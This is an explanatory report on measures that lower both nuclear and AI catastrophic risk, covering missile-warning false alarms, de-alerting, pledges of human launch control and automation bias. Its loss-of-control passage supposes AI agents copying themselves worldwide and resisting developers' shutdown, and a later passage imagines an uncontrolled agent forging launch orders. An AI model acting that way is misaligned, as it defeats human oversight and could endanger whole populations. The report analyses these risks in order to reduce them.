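# Interventions that reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk

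## How nuclear and AI risks connect

A shared intervention lowers the probability or the harm of both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. Candidates include taking nuclear missiles off high alert, keeping AI out of launch decisions, hotlines between leaders, talks between the major powers, ways to check that countries are keeping their agreements, and food supplies that could feed people if ordinary farming collapsed. A catastrophe here means severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A single warhead hitting one city would be horrific but would not meet this definition.

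Judging any of these measures takes some idea of how each disaster would come about.

### How a nuclear launch happens

Every nuclear-armed state needs a way to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of its own weapons. The sensors, communication links, procedures and people that do this make up its nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

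*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, traces the American missile-warning chain. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three command centers: the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Within minutes, warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that missiles are on the way. If the threat looks real, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, up to the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably include the president immediately.

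Ground-based radar can check warnings from infrared sensors. Five radar sites, in places as far apart as Greenland and California, can detect long-range missiles about ten minutes into their flight. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so the same glitch should not affect both. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure may decide before the radars can confirm or contradict the warning.

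In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and he needs nobody's consent. A military aide carries a briefcase with a book of ready-made strike options. The president picks one, or asks for something else, and proves his identity with a code on a plastic card. The Pentagon's command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews get the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

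All of this has to happen before the incoming weapons arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detecting, reporting and launching, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

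Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. A president might do this because silos cannot move, and waiting could mean losing the missiles inside them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survived an attack. The president can also wait, because American submarines at sea might well survive and bombers can take off early in a crisis. An error in the warning system is much more dangerous to a state that launches on warning than to one that relies on a second strike, because the latter can wait to see whether anything explodes.

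### Three kinds of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe has no equivalent timetable, because the term covers events that unfold in quite different ways. It means a global catastrophe that results from misuse of AI, an AI system's failure in a critical role, or loss of control of AI.

Misuse requires someone with a harmful aim, such as a terrorist who gets an AI model to help make and spread an engineered virus. Failure in a critical role can happen without bad intent, for example if software that balances a continent's electricity supply misreads an ordinary fault and blacks out hundreds of millions of people for months. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For example, AI agents might copy themselves onto computers around the world and keep pursuing a goal after their developers have tried to shut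 them down. Leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes that warning in arguing that nobody can now govern nuclear and AI dangers separately.

### Four connections

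The most direct connection is that AI can help start a nuclear war. A common fear is that an AI would launch the weapons itself, and some research seems to support this. In simulated international crises at King's College London, language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that such simulations assume leaders would let AI make the most important decision of their lives, when no leader would agree to that. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

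That is a good argument against expecting leaders to delegate a launch, but it is less reassuring about what happens before the order. Software may already have sorted the information that reaches the conference, and this could mislead a president who has under ten minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that current systems can amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots and flood them with information in a crisis.

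AI Frontiers argues that AI makes a war that humans start more likely, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Its example of speed is hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors. Defenders detect them later, which can cut the time for checking a warning and choosing a response from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. AI in conventional weapons could also raise the risk if an autonomous system struck a site that a rival's nuclear forces depend on. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that likely had nuclear-related roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, which they had time to do.

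It is hard for outsiders to tell how much AI is already used in NC3. According to the Arms Control Association, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to nuclear command. The News (2026), reporting on the SIPRI yearbook, says AI's role so far is probably confined to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. Not every use is dangerous. American early warning is already partly automated, and Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how the system processes and verifies information. Better verification would reduce false alarms, provided the people reading the output know when to doubt it.

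One intervention aimed at this connection is the fail-safe review, a search through a country's nuclear systems for faults that could lead to unauthorized or mistaken use. The US Congress ordered one in its defense act for 2022, mainly because of the risk of cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Pledges to keep humans in control of launch decisions are also aimed at the connection between nuclear and AI risks.

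Rivalry between the major powers can raise both risks even if AI is never used in nuclear weapons systems. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that states may come to see military AI as a race and deploy unsafe technology too early. He noted that people have the same worry about far more advanced AI. Leaders may find an AI race harder to leave than a nuclear one. China has long deterred the United States with a much smaller arsenal, now about 16% of the American warhead count by AI Frontiers' figures. Few leaders would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI capability, especially if they suspect that whoever falls behind can never catch up.

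Talks between the major powers are the obvious intervention, but recent talks have produced little. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were a good thing. Both subjects came up on the same trip, which shows that the same diplomacy can address them, but it is little evidence of whether that diplomacy will succeed.

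A third, practical link is that both problems call for the same skills and institutions. Agreements to limit warheads or AI training would need negotiators, lawyers, intelligence analysts and ways to verify that the other side is keeping its word. One intervention that draws on this overlap is research on adapting nuclear inspection methods to data centers. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, and outsiders can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers, but AI Frontiers notes that a rival's AI capabilities are far harder to judge. Arms control skills therefore probably transfer better to AI hardware than to the models running on it.

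Cuts to shared institutions can also weaken efforts to reduce both risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes funding cuts at the US State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation office. According to the report, these cuts make the government less able to carry out a new nuclear treaty, even if one became politically possible. An AI agreement that relied on specialists from these offices would presumably face the same shortage.

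Finally, both kinds of catastrophe can cause widespread hunger. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years, causing the cold and crop failure known as nuclear winter. An AI-aided attack on power grids, or a failure of the software that runs them, could stop water pumps, refrigeration and fertilizer plants. Resilient foods, which producers can make at scale with little sunlight or after other severe shocks to agriculture, are meant to reduce hunger in both cases. They might not be enough if an AI system were still working against the survivors. Ruhl compares such measures to seat belts, which don't prevent crashes. He favors them because he thinks the largest nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small ones, so much of the expected harm lies in wars where limiting the damage would matter most.

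### Shared pathways and separate dangers

These connections do not all produce the same kind of benefit. Some are shared pathways, meaning courses of events that count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. Suppose an AI program that combines satellite and radar data mistakes a harmless rocket for the start of an attack, officers trust it, and the president launches on warning. A nuclear analyst would classify the result as accidental nuclear war, and an AI analyst would classify the same war as failure in a critical role. A review that finds the fault in time removes a single danger, so counting the whole benefit under both nuclear and AI risk would double the true total.

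Easing the rivalry between the United States and China could make a nuclear war over Taiwan less likely, including one in which AI played no part. It could also make either government less inclined to rush out an AI system that nobody can control, which could cause a disaster without nuclear weapons. These disasters are separate, so the benefits of avoiding them add up.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether an intervention would still be useful, first in a world without AI and then in one without nuclear weapons. Testing the AI tools in a nuclear warning system would be useful in neither, while better relations between great powers and resilient foods would be useful in both. Many interventions are mixtures. For example, talks between great powers would also lower the chance of a nuclear war that starts with an AI error, and that part of their benefit counts only once because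 it comes through the pathway the two risks share.

### The setting in 2026

Militaries now use AI in combat on a large scale. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and AI helped track and sort them. Iran also used AI for targeting. None of this involved nuclear weapons, but it shows how fast events in a modern war can unfold around the people who would have to make a nuclear decision.

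New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but never took up the offer, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Ten months later there were no negotiations with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

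SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total has generally fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than countries deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising in the coming years. American and Russian stockpiles held roughly steady in 2025, while China's, at about 620 warheads, is growing faster than any other. About 4,012 warheads worldwide were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, ready for use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

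## False alarms, launch on warning and taking missiles off alert

The safety of launch on warning depends on how reliable the warnings are, and they have been wrong many times. Nobody has launched because of a false alarm, but how reassuring that is depends on what prevented a launch each time and whether it would do so again.

### From sensor alert to launch order

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts the conference calls US officers held to assess warnings. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 of the more serious kind. Only four warnings in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint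 Chiefs of Staff. Officers had never called a missile attack conference, the final step, which includes the president.

False alarms are common because satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other heat sources in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket engine.

All these calls have to be made before a missile arrives. During a false alarm in November 1979, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, took eight minutes to assess the warning, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. A similar delay, plus one minute to send an order and two to launch missiles from silos, would use 11 of the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive from Russia. Aides would use many of the other 19 to find the president and explain the options. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15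 minutes, leaving only four after the same 11 were used.

When a warning system falsely reported a submarine missile off Oregon, William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", in a record quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The shorter flight time of submarine missiles may be the one that matters in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that these missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning system and its command posts before the land-based missiles arrived.

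### What stopped the false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live displays. The report says newspapers distorted this when they wrote that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The simulation was realistic, so little on the screens showed that the attack was false. But radar sites reported no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough that staff had doubts from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'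 *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers realized within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing and the command posts had different, apparently random numbers. Engineers then added an automatic check for the error, but when the error recurred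 on June 6, the check didn't catch it in time and the crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Odom called his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. June fits better, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. rather than at night, and because 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced.

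Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. Auditors from the GAO, Congress's watchdog, said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both statements can be true because bombers can be recalled. But Soviet officers might have detected the American alert and raised their own, and a US defense official would not rule out such a chain reaction when journalists asked about it.

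Stanislav Petrov's alarm came at a much more dangerous time, on September 26, 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, responsible for checking warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile, then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that the probable cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up near the equinox. The reflected light looked like rocket exhaust.

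Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were "50/50". According to Chatham House, a London think tank, he did so because he had no confirmation from radar, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. He was on duty only because a colleague was sick, and another officer might well have passed the warning on as real. It is less clear what would have happened next, because Petrov had no power to launch anything, and Chatham House notes a common belief that the Soviet Union planned at the time to launch only once under attack.

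It is less clear that the last well-known case was dangerous. On January 25, 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of a missile launched from a submarine to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Within minutes, the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Boris Yeltsin then announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

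In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, a former CIA official calls the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig's version seems more likely because one missile is a very poor reason to fire hundreds, but he relies partly on unnamed people who knew the system.

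### How AI could change early warning

Independent sensors showed that the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false. In 1983, one officer had to judge whether the alarm was real. AI could affect both the sensor data and the human judgment, and the US military is already working on AI for missile warning. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

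Such software learns from examples, but the most important ones are missing because nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack. Developers have to rely on test launches and simulations instead. The 1979 alarm came from a simulation, and software trained on similar ones might have rated it a near-perfect match for an attack. The examples can also leave out harmless events so rare that nobody thought to include them, such as the clouds in Petrov's case.

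An enemy could also feed false signals to the sensors or tamper with the training data. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the military should require two AI systems, with different algorithms and data, to confirm each other's warnings, as satellites and radars do now. That would make deception harder, but both systems could still fail in the same way if neither had been trained on data from a real attack.

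AI might also make a false alarm more convincing. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile being fueled. If it reports "preparing to launch" rather than "fueling", it goes well beyond what the sensors detected. Merging all the information into one assessment could also hide disagreements like the one between command posts that helped expose the fault in June 1980. Faster analysis would not necessarily give a president more time, because commanders might plan to respond sooner or the other side might speed up too.

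There is also a serious case that AI could improve early warning. PBS argues that the main strategic role of early warning has been to reassure leaders that they were not under attack, and better sensing could do that faster. Agahi notes that software could spot unusual readings from a broken sensor. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people.

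Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, adds that AI should be compared with what presidents have now, which is a short list of plans and a few minutes to choose. AI could help a president adapt a strike to spare some targets and estimate the civilian deaths. This is a good argument about how to choose a strike, but in a false alarm the important decision is whether to strike at all. More flexible options might even make launching seem more manageable.

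Operators can also trust a more accurate warning system too much. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that a malfunction in the American system could be extremely dangerous because its operators trust it so much. Petrov doubted the alarm he saw partly because he knew his system was bad.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

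yearly risk = false alarms reaching leaders per year × chance of launch given a false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a more detailed model, with diagrams of how failures combine and the mathematics of randomly timed events. The simpler model here is enough to compare policies. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | False alarms reaching leaders per year | Chance of launch per alarm | Yearly risk |
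|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI doubles the number of alarms | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| AI makes alarms five times as persuasive | 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI does both | 0.2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI removes 80% of alarms, but leaders trust the rest five times as much | 0.02 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No launch on warning | 0.1 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
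| No launch on warning, and AI does both | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

If AI removes most false alarms but makes the rest more believable, the risk of a mistaken launch can stay the same. In that case, a military that tracked only the number of false alarms would wrongly conclude that it had greatly reduced the risk.

In this example, abandoning launch on warning makes a launch 50 times less likely per alarm. Some risk remains because a frightened president could ignore the policy. Since the two factors multiply, any risk added by AI also becomes 50 times smaller. In the worst case, AI adds 9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk under launch on warning, and less than 2 in 100,000 without it.

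Nobody knows the real values. No false alarm has led to a launch, so the second factor has to be estimated by judgment. The two factors also tend to rise together in a crisis, when military movements produce more odd signals and leaders are more ready to believe that an alarm is real.

### Options for slowing a launch

De-alerting means physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch.

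Storing warheads apart from their missiles would delay a launch, probably by days for the first missiles and weeks for a whole force, because crews would have to bring each warhead back and mount it. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no warheads, much as they counted warheads under New START, but they would need regular access to secret sites.

Blocking the launch switches is an easier way to take missiles off alert, and it is also easier to reverse. Technicians set a safety switch in each silo so that a launch command has no effect, and someone has to return to the silo to reset it. Resetting the switches for the roughly 400 American silo missiles, which are spread over several states, would take hours or days. President George H. W. Bush took part of the American force off alert in 1991. Satellites can't detect the position of a switch, so other countries would need inspectors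 or a visible barrier, such as a heavy weight on the silo door, to confirm that the missiles were off alert.

The United States could also retire its silo missiles and rely on submarines and bombers. This would be the easiest option to verify, because satellites could photograph the destruction of the silos and reversing the decision would take years. That delay would also make it the hardest option to undo if it proved to be a mistake.

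Under a policy of riding out an attack, the missiles stay ready to launch, but the president plans to wait until warheads have landed. That would take at most about half an hour, and the president could then wait as long as they wanted before responding. A government could adopt this policy immediately at almost no cost, but outsiders could not verify it. In a paper for the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, Phillips recommends rejecting launch on warning, both for the immediate benefits and as a step towards physical measures.

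Verification has long been an obstacle to taking missiles off alert. According to *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, neither Washington nor Moscow would accept the intrusive checks involved in removing warheads or limiting submarine patrols. Podvig argued in a 2005 policy memo that verification prevents de-alerting from being effective. One reason to agree is that a state that has visibly taken its missiles off alert must also visibly put them back on, which in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

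*Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* recommends that a country instead take its missiles off alert unilaterally, without verification. This gives a rival no assurance, but it can still prevent the country's own mistakes, which is the purpose of de-alerting.

Taking only some missiles off alert may do little. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, found that limiting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the danger, because Russian forces would still be about as vulnerable to a first strike.

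### Objections

Critics worry that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter in a Hoover Institution book, replies that today's forces already rush to higher readiness in a crisis, and that planners can design de-alerted forces to reduce the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) suggests removing rapid-launch options from American war plans, so that the military would not return the missiles to high alert. In an article reported by Common Dreams (2015), American and Russian generals similarly argued that giving up launch on warning would not start a race, since neither side would need to re-alert. These replies work if each country has enough other weapons that would survive an attack, because a country that needed its de-alerted missiles to retaliate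 would still have a reason to race.

Another objection is that silo missiles might not survive the wait. This matters less for the United States, which has submarines, than for Russia, whose forces are more vulnerable to a first strike. Even so, some Russians wanted to end the policy, including Vladimir Dvorkin, a former director of a Russian defense ministry research institute. Although he had seen no danger in the Norwegian rocket alarm, Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urged the American and Russian presidents to abandon launch on warning together.

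The remaining objection is that promising to wait would weaken deterrence. An enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack if it can't tell whether the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive, and the promise would remove that doubt. The generals and the Union of Concerned Scientists answer that retaliation would remain certain. That seems right for the United States as long as its submarines stay hidden and somebody can still send them orders after an attack. If AI made submarines easy to find, the argument for waiting would become much weaker. For now, the certainty of retaliation from the sea probably deters more than doubt about the silos.

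### Alert postures in 2025 and 2026

Hays writes that the United States deliberately keeps it unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or after riding out the whole attack, and that its plans contain elements of all three.

Russia's posture is also uncertain. The generals' article treated launch on warning as the policy of both countries, while Podvig says the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions. Russia may keep both options open. Its ability to launch on warning has probably declined. In December 2025 Podvig reported that only one Russian early-warning satellite appeared to be working, although he wrote a few days later that the satellites might "not be dead yet". In 1983, radar alone gave Soviet leaders about 15 minutes of warning, half of what they hoped to get from satellites. Without the satellites, Russia could give up launching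 on warning or act on weaker evidence. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* argued, when the system was decaying in an earlier period, that other countries should encourage Russia to change its procedures and should not help repair the system.

SIPRI counts few, if any, Chinese warheads on high alert. But the Pentagon has said since 2020 that China is moving towards launch on warning, with more missiles in silos and its own early-warning satellites. China would then face the false-alarm problem with less experience than Russia. Forden and colleagues noted that Russia, after its early-warning failure in 1983, built up more than 15 years of data on natural events that can cause false detections.

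### Which AI dangers de-alerting covers

De-alerting protects against any AI error that could cause a war only through a hasty launch, including misread sensor data, forged warnings and overconfident summaries. It works even if nobody has found the fault in the software, which is especially useful when the software changes every few months. Physical measures, such as blocking a launch switch or removing warheads, protect against more than a policy of riding out attacks does, because they could also prevent a nuclear strike if a hacker or an AI agent outside human control forged a valid launch order.

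Taking missiles off alert does much less to reduce the risk from wars that leaders choose to escalate. Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command, because a country whose nuclear-related sites came under conventional attack might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. If its missiles took longer to launch, its leaders would have time to find out more, but their forces would still have been damaged and they would be under pressure to respond.

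De-alerting also has no effect on engineered viruses, failing power grids or runaway AI agents that never interact with nuclear weapons. It therefore helps prevent an AI catastrophe only through pathways that AI and nuclear risk share, and that benefit should be counted only once.

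## Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

Pledges of human control aim to ensure that a person can catch an AI system's mistake and that no nuclear weapon is launched until a person agrees. Taking missiles off alert gives people more time to notice such a mistake. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a pledge of human control in some form. The pledges differ in how much of the launch process they cover, and no government can verify whether another is complying.

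### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorized. The US Defense Department adopted roughly that definition in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself but a person supervises it and can stop it, and out of the loop if the system acts with no human involvement.

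For nuclear weapons, the important difference between having a human in the loop and a human on the loop is whether missiles launch when nobody acts. If a warning arrives and aides can't find the president, a system with a human in the loop keeps the missiles in their silos, but a system with a human on the loop launches them because nobody stopped it. An organization can drift from one arrangement to the other without changing its rules. Officers who approve the computer's recommendation in every exercise and have only a minute to object are formally in the loop, but they act more like supervisors of an automatic process.

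Governments have not agreed on what these terms mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) concludes that the lack of shared definitions is still holding back common rules and standards. Russia raised the same problem at the United Nations in December 2024, when it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear meaning in international law. The objection is correct, although it also suits Russia's interest in having few limits on its weapons.

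### What governments have promised

In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to discuss AI with Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in August 2022, in a paper submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use.

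The word "informing" extends the pledge from the order itself to the warnings and assessments behind it. But Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the paper never mentions AI. Shanahan, a retired US general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that the State Department put very similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI. The published declaration did not mention nuclear weapons.

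China agreed to a narrower statement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese experts had already explored the subject in unofficial talks. The statement was one nonbinding sentence, without definitions or any means of verification. That probably made it easier to accept, since neither side had to reveal or change anything about its command system.

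The US Congress then wrote a version of the principle into its defense act for 2025. Under Section 1638, the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A positive action requires somebody to act, so failing to object would not be enough. But this wording does not cover how the president reaches a decision.

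The table sorts the statements that the Arms Control Association has collected by whether they also cover the information behind a decision.

| Statement | The decision or order | The information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's defense AI strategy, June 2022 | Yes, as "human political control" | Not mentioned |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |
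| US Congress, Section 1638 | Yes, for carrying out the president's decision | Not mentioned |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Human control of weapons and "ultimate responsibility" | Not mentioned |
| India, February 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Yes, human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |
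| Pakistan, in a UN submission and a 2024 summit document | Yes | Yes, in the summit document |

France's report to the 2026 conference referred back to the 2022 pledge. The association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all critical actions in informing the president. The Trump administration's 2026 report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats the two as the same policy, and they probably are. But the change in wording could matter, because a government could more easily claim to meet the newer version with one person at the end of a long automated chain.

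The latest pledge is broader but vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control, and Bessent did not define "major". A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

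### How AI can shape a decision it does not make

US military doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. A pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions covers only the last two. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, reports that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts elsewhere, on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

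AI can affect monitoring by filtering warnings. Software has to discard most of what sensors pick up, so officers see only what remains. Some warning sensors already include simple AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

A program can also influence the decision more subtly, by ranking the options. If it sorts possible responses by how much of the enemy's force each would destroy, waiting 20 minutes for better information would come last or drop off the screen, because waiting destroys nothing. The president would still choose freely from the list, and the program would not violate any of the pledges in the table.

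Errors in planning can stay hidden for years. If a language model drafts a strike plan in peacetime, officers will review it, but they may miss a faulty assumption, such as that the enemy would not retaliate after a limited strike. A president might later have five minutes to decide whether to use that plan, and nobody would have time to reread it.

AI outside the nuclear system may also influence launch decisions. Shanahan worries about conventional intelligence tools and office language models, because leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. One program's output can become another's input, which could make a single error look like agreement between several sources. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended when independent sensors contradicted them, but comparing reports is much less useful if they all draw on the same mistaken summary.

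The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. Stanislav Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the alarm he saw in 1983, but an officer who receives only a finished assessment may have no independent reason to doubt it.

### Experiments on automation bias

How much this matters depends partly on whether people notice when AI advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

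In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They also read that the adviser either had extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people more willing to defer. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which is worrying for people who must interpret ambiguous signals quickly.

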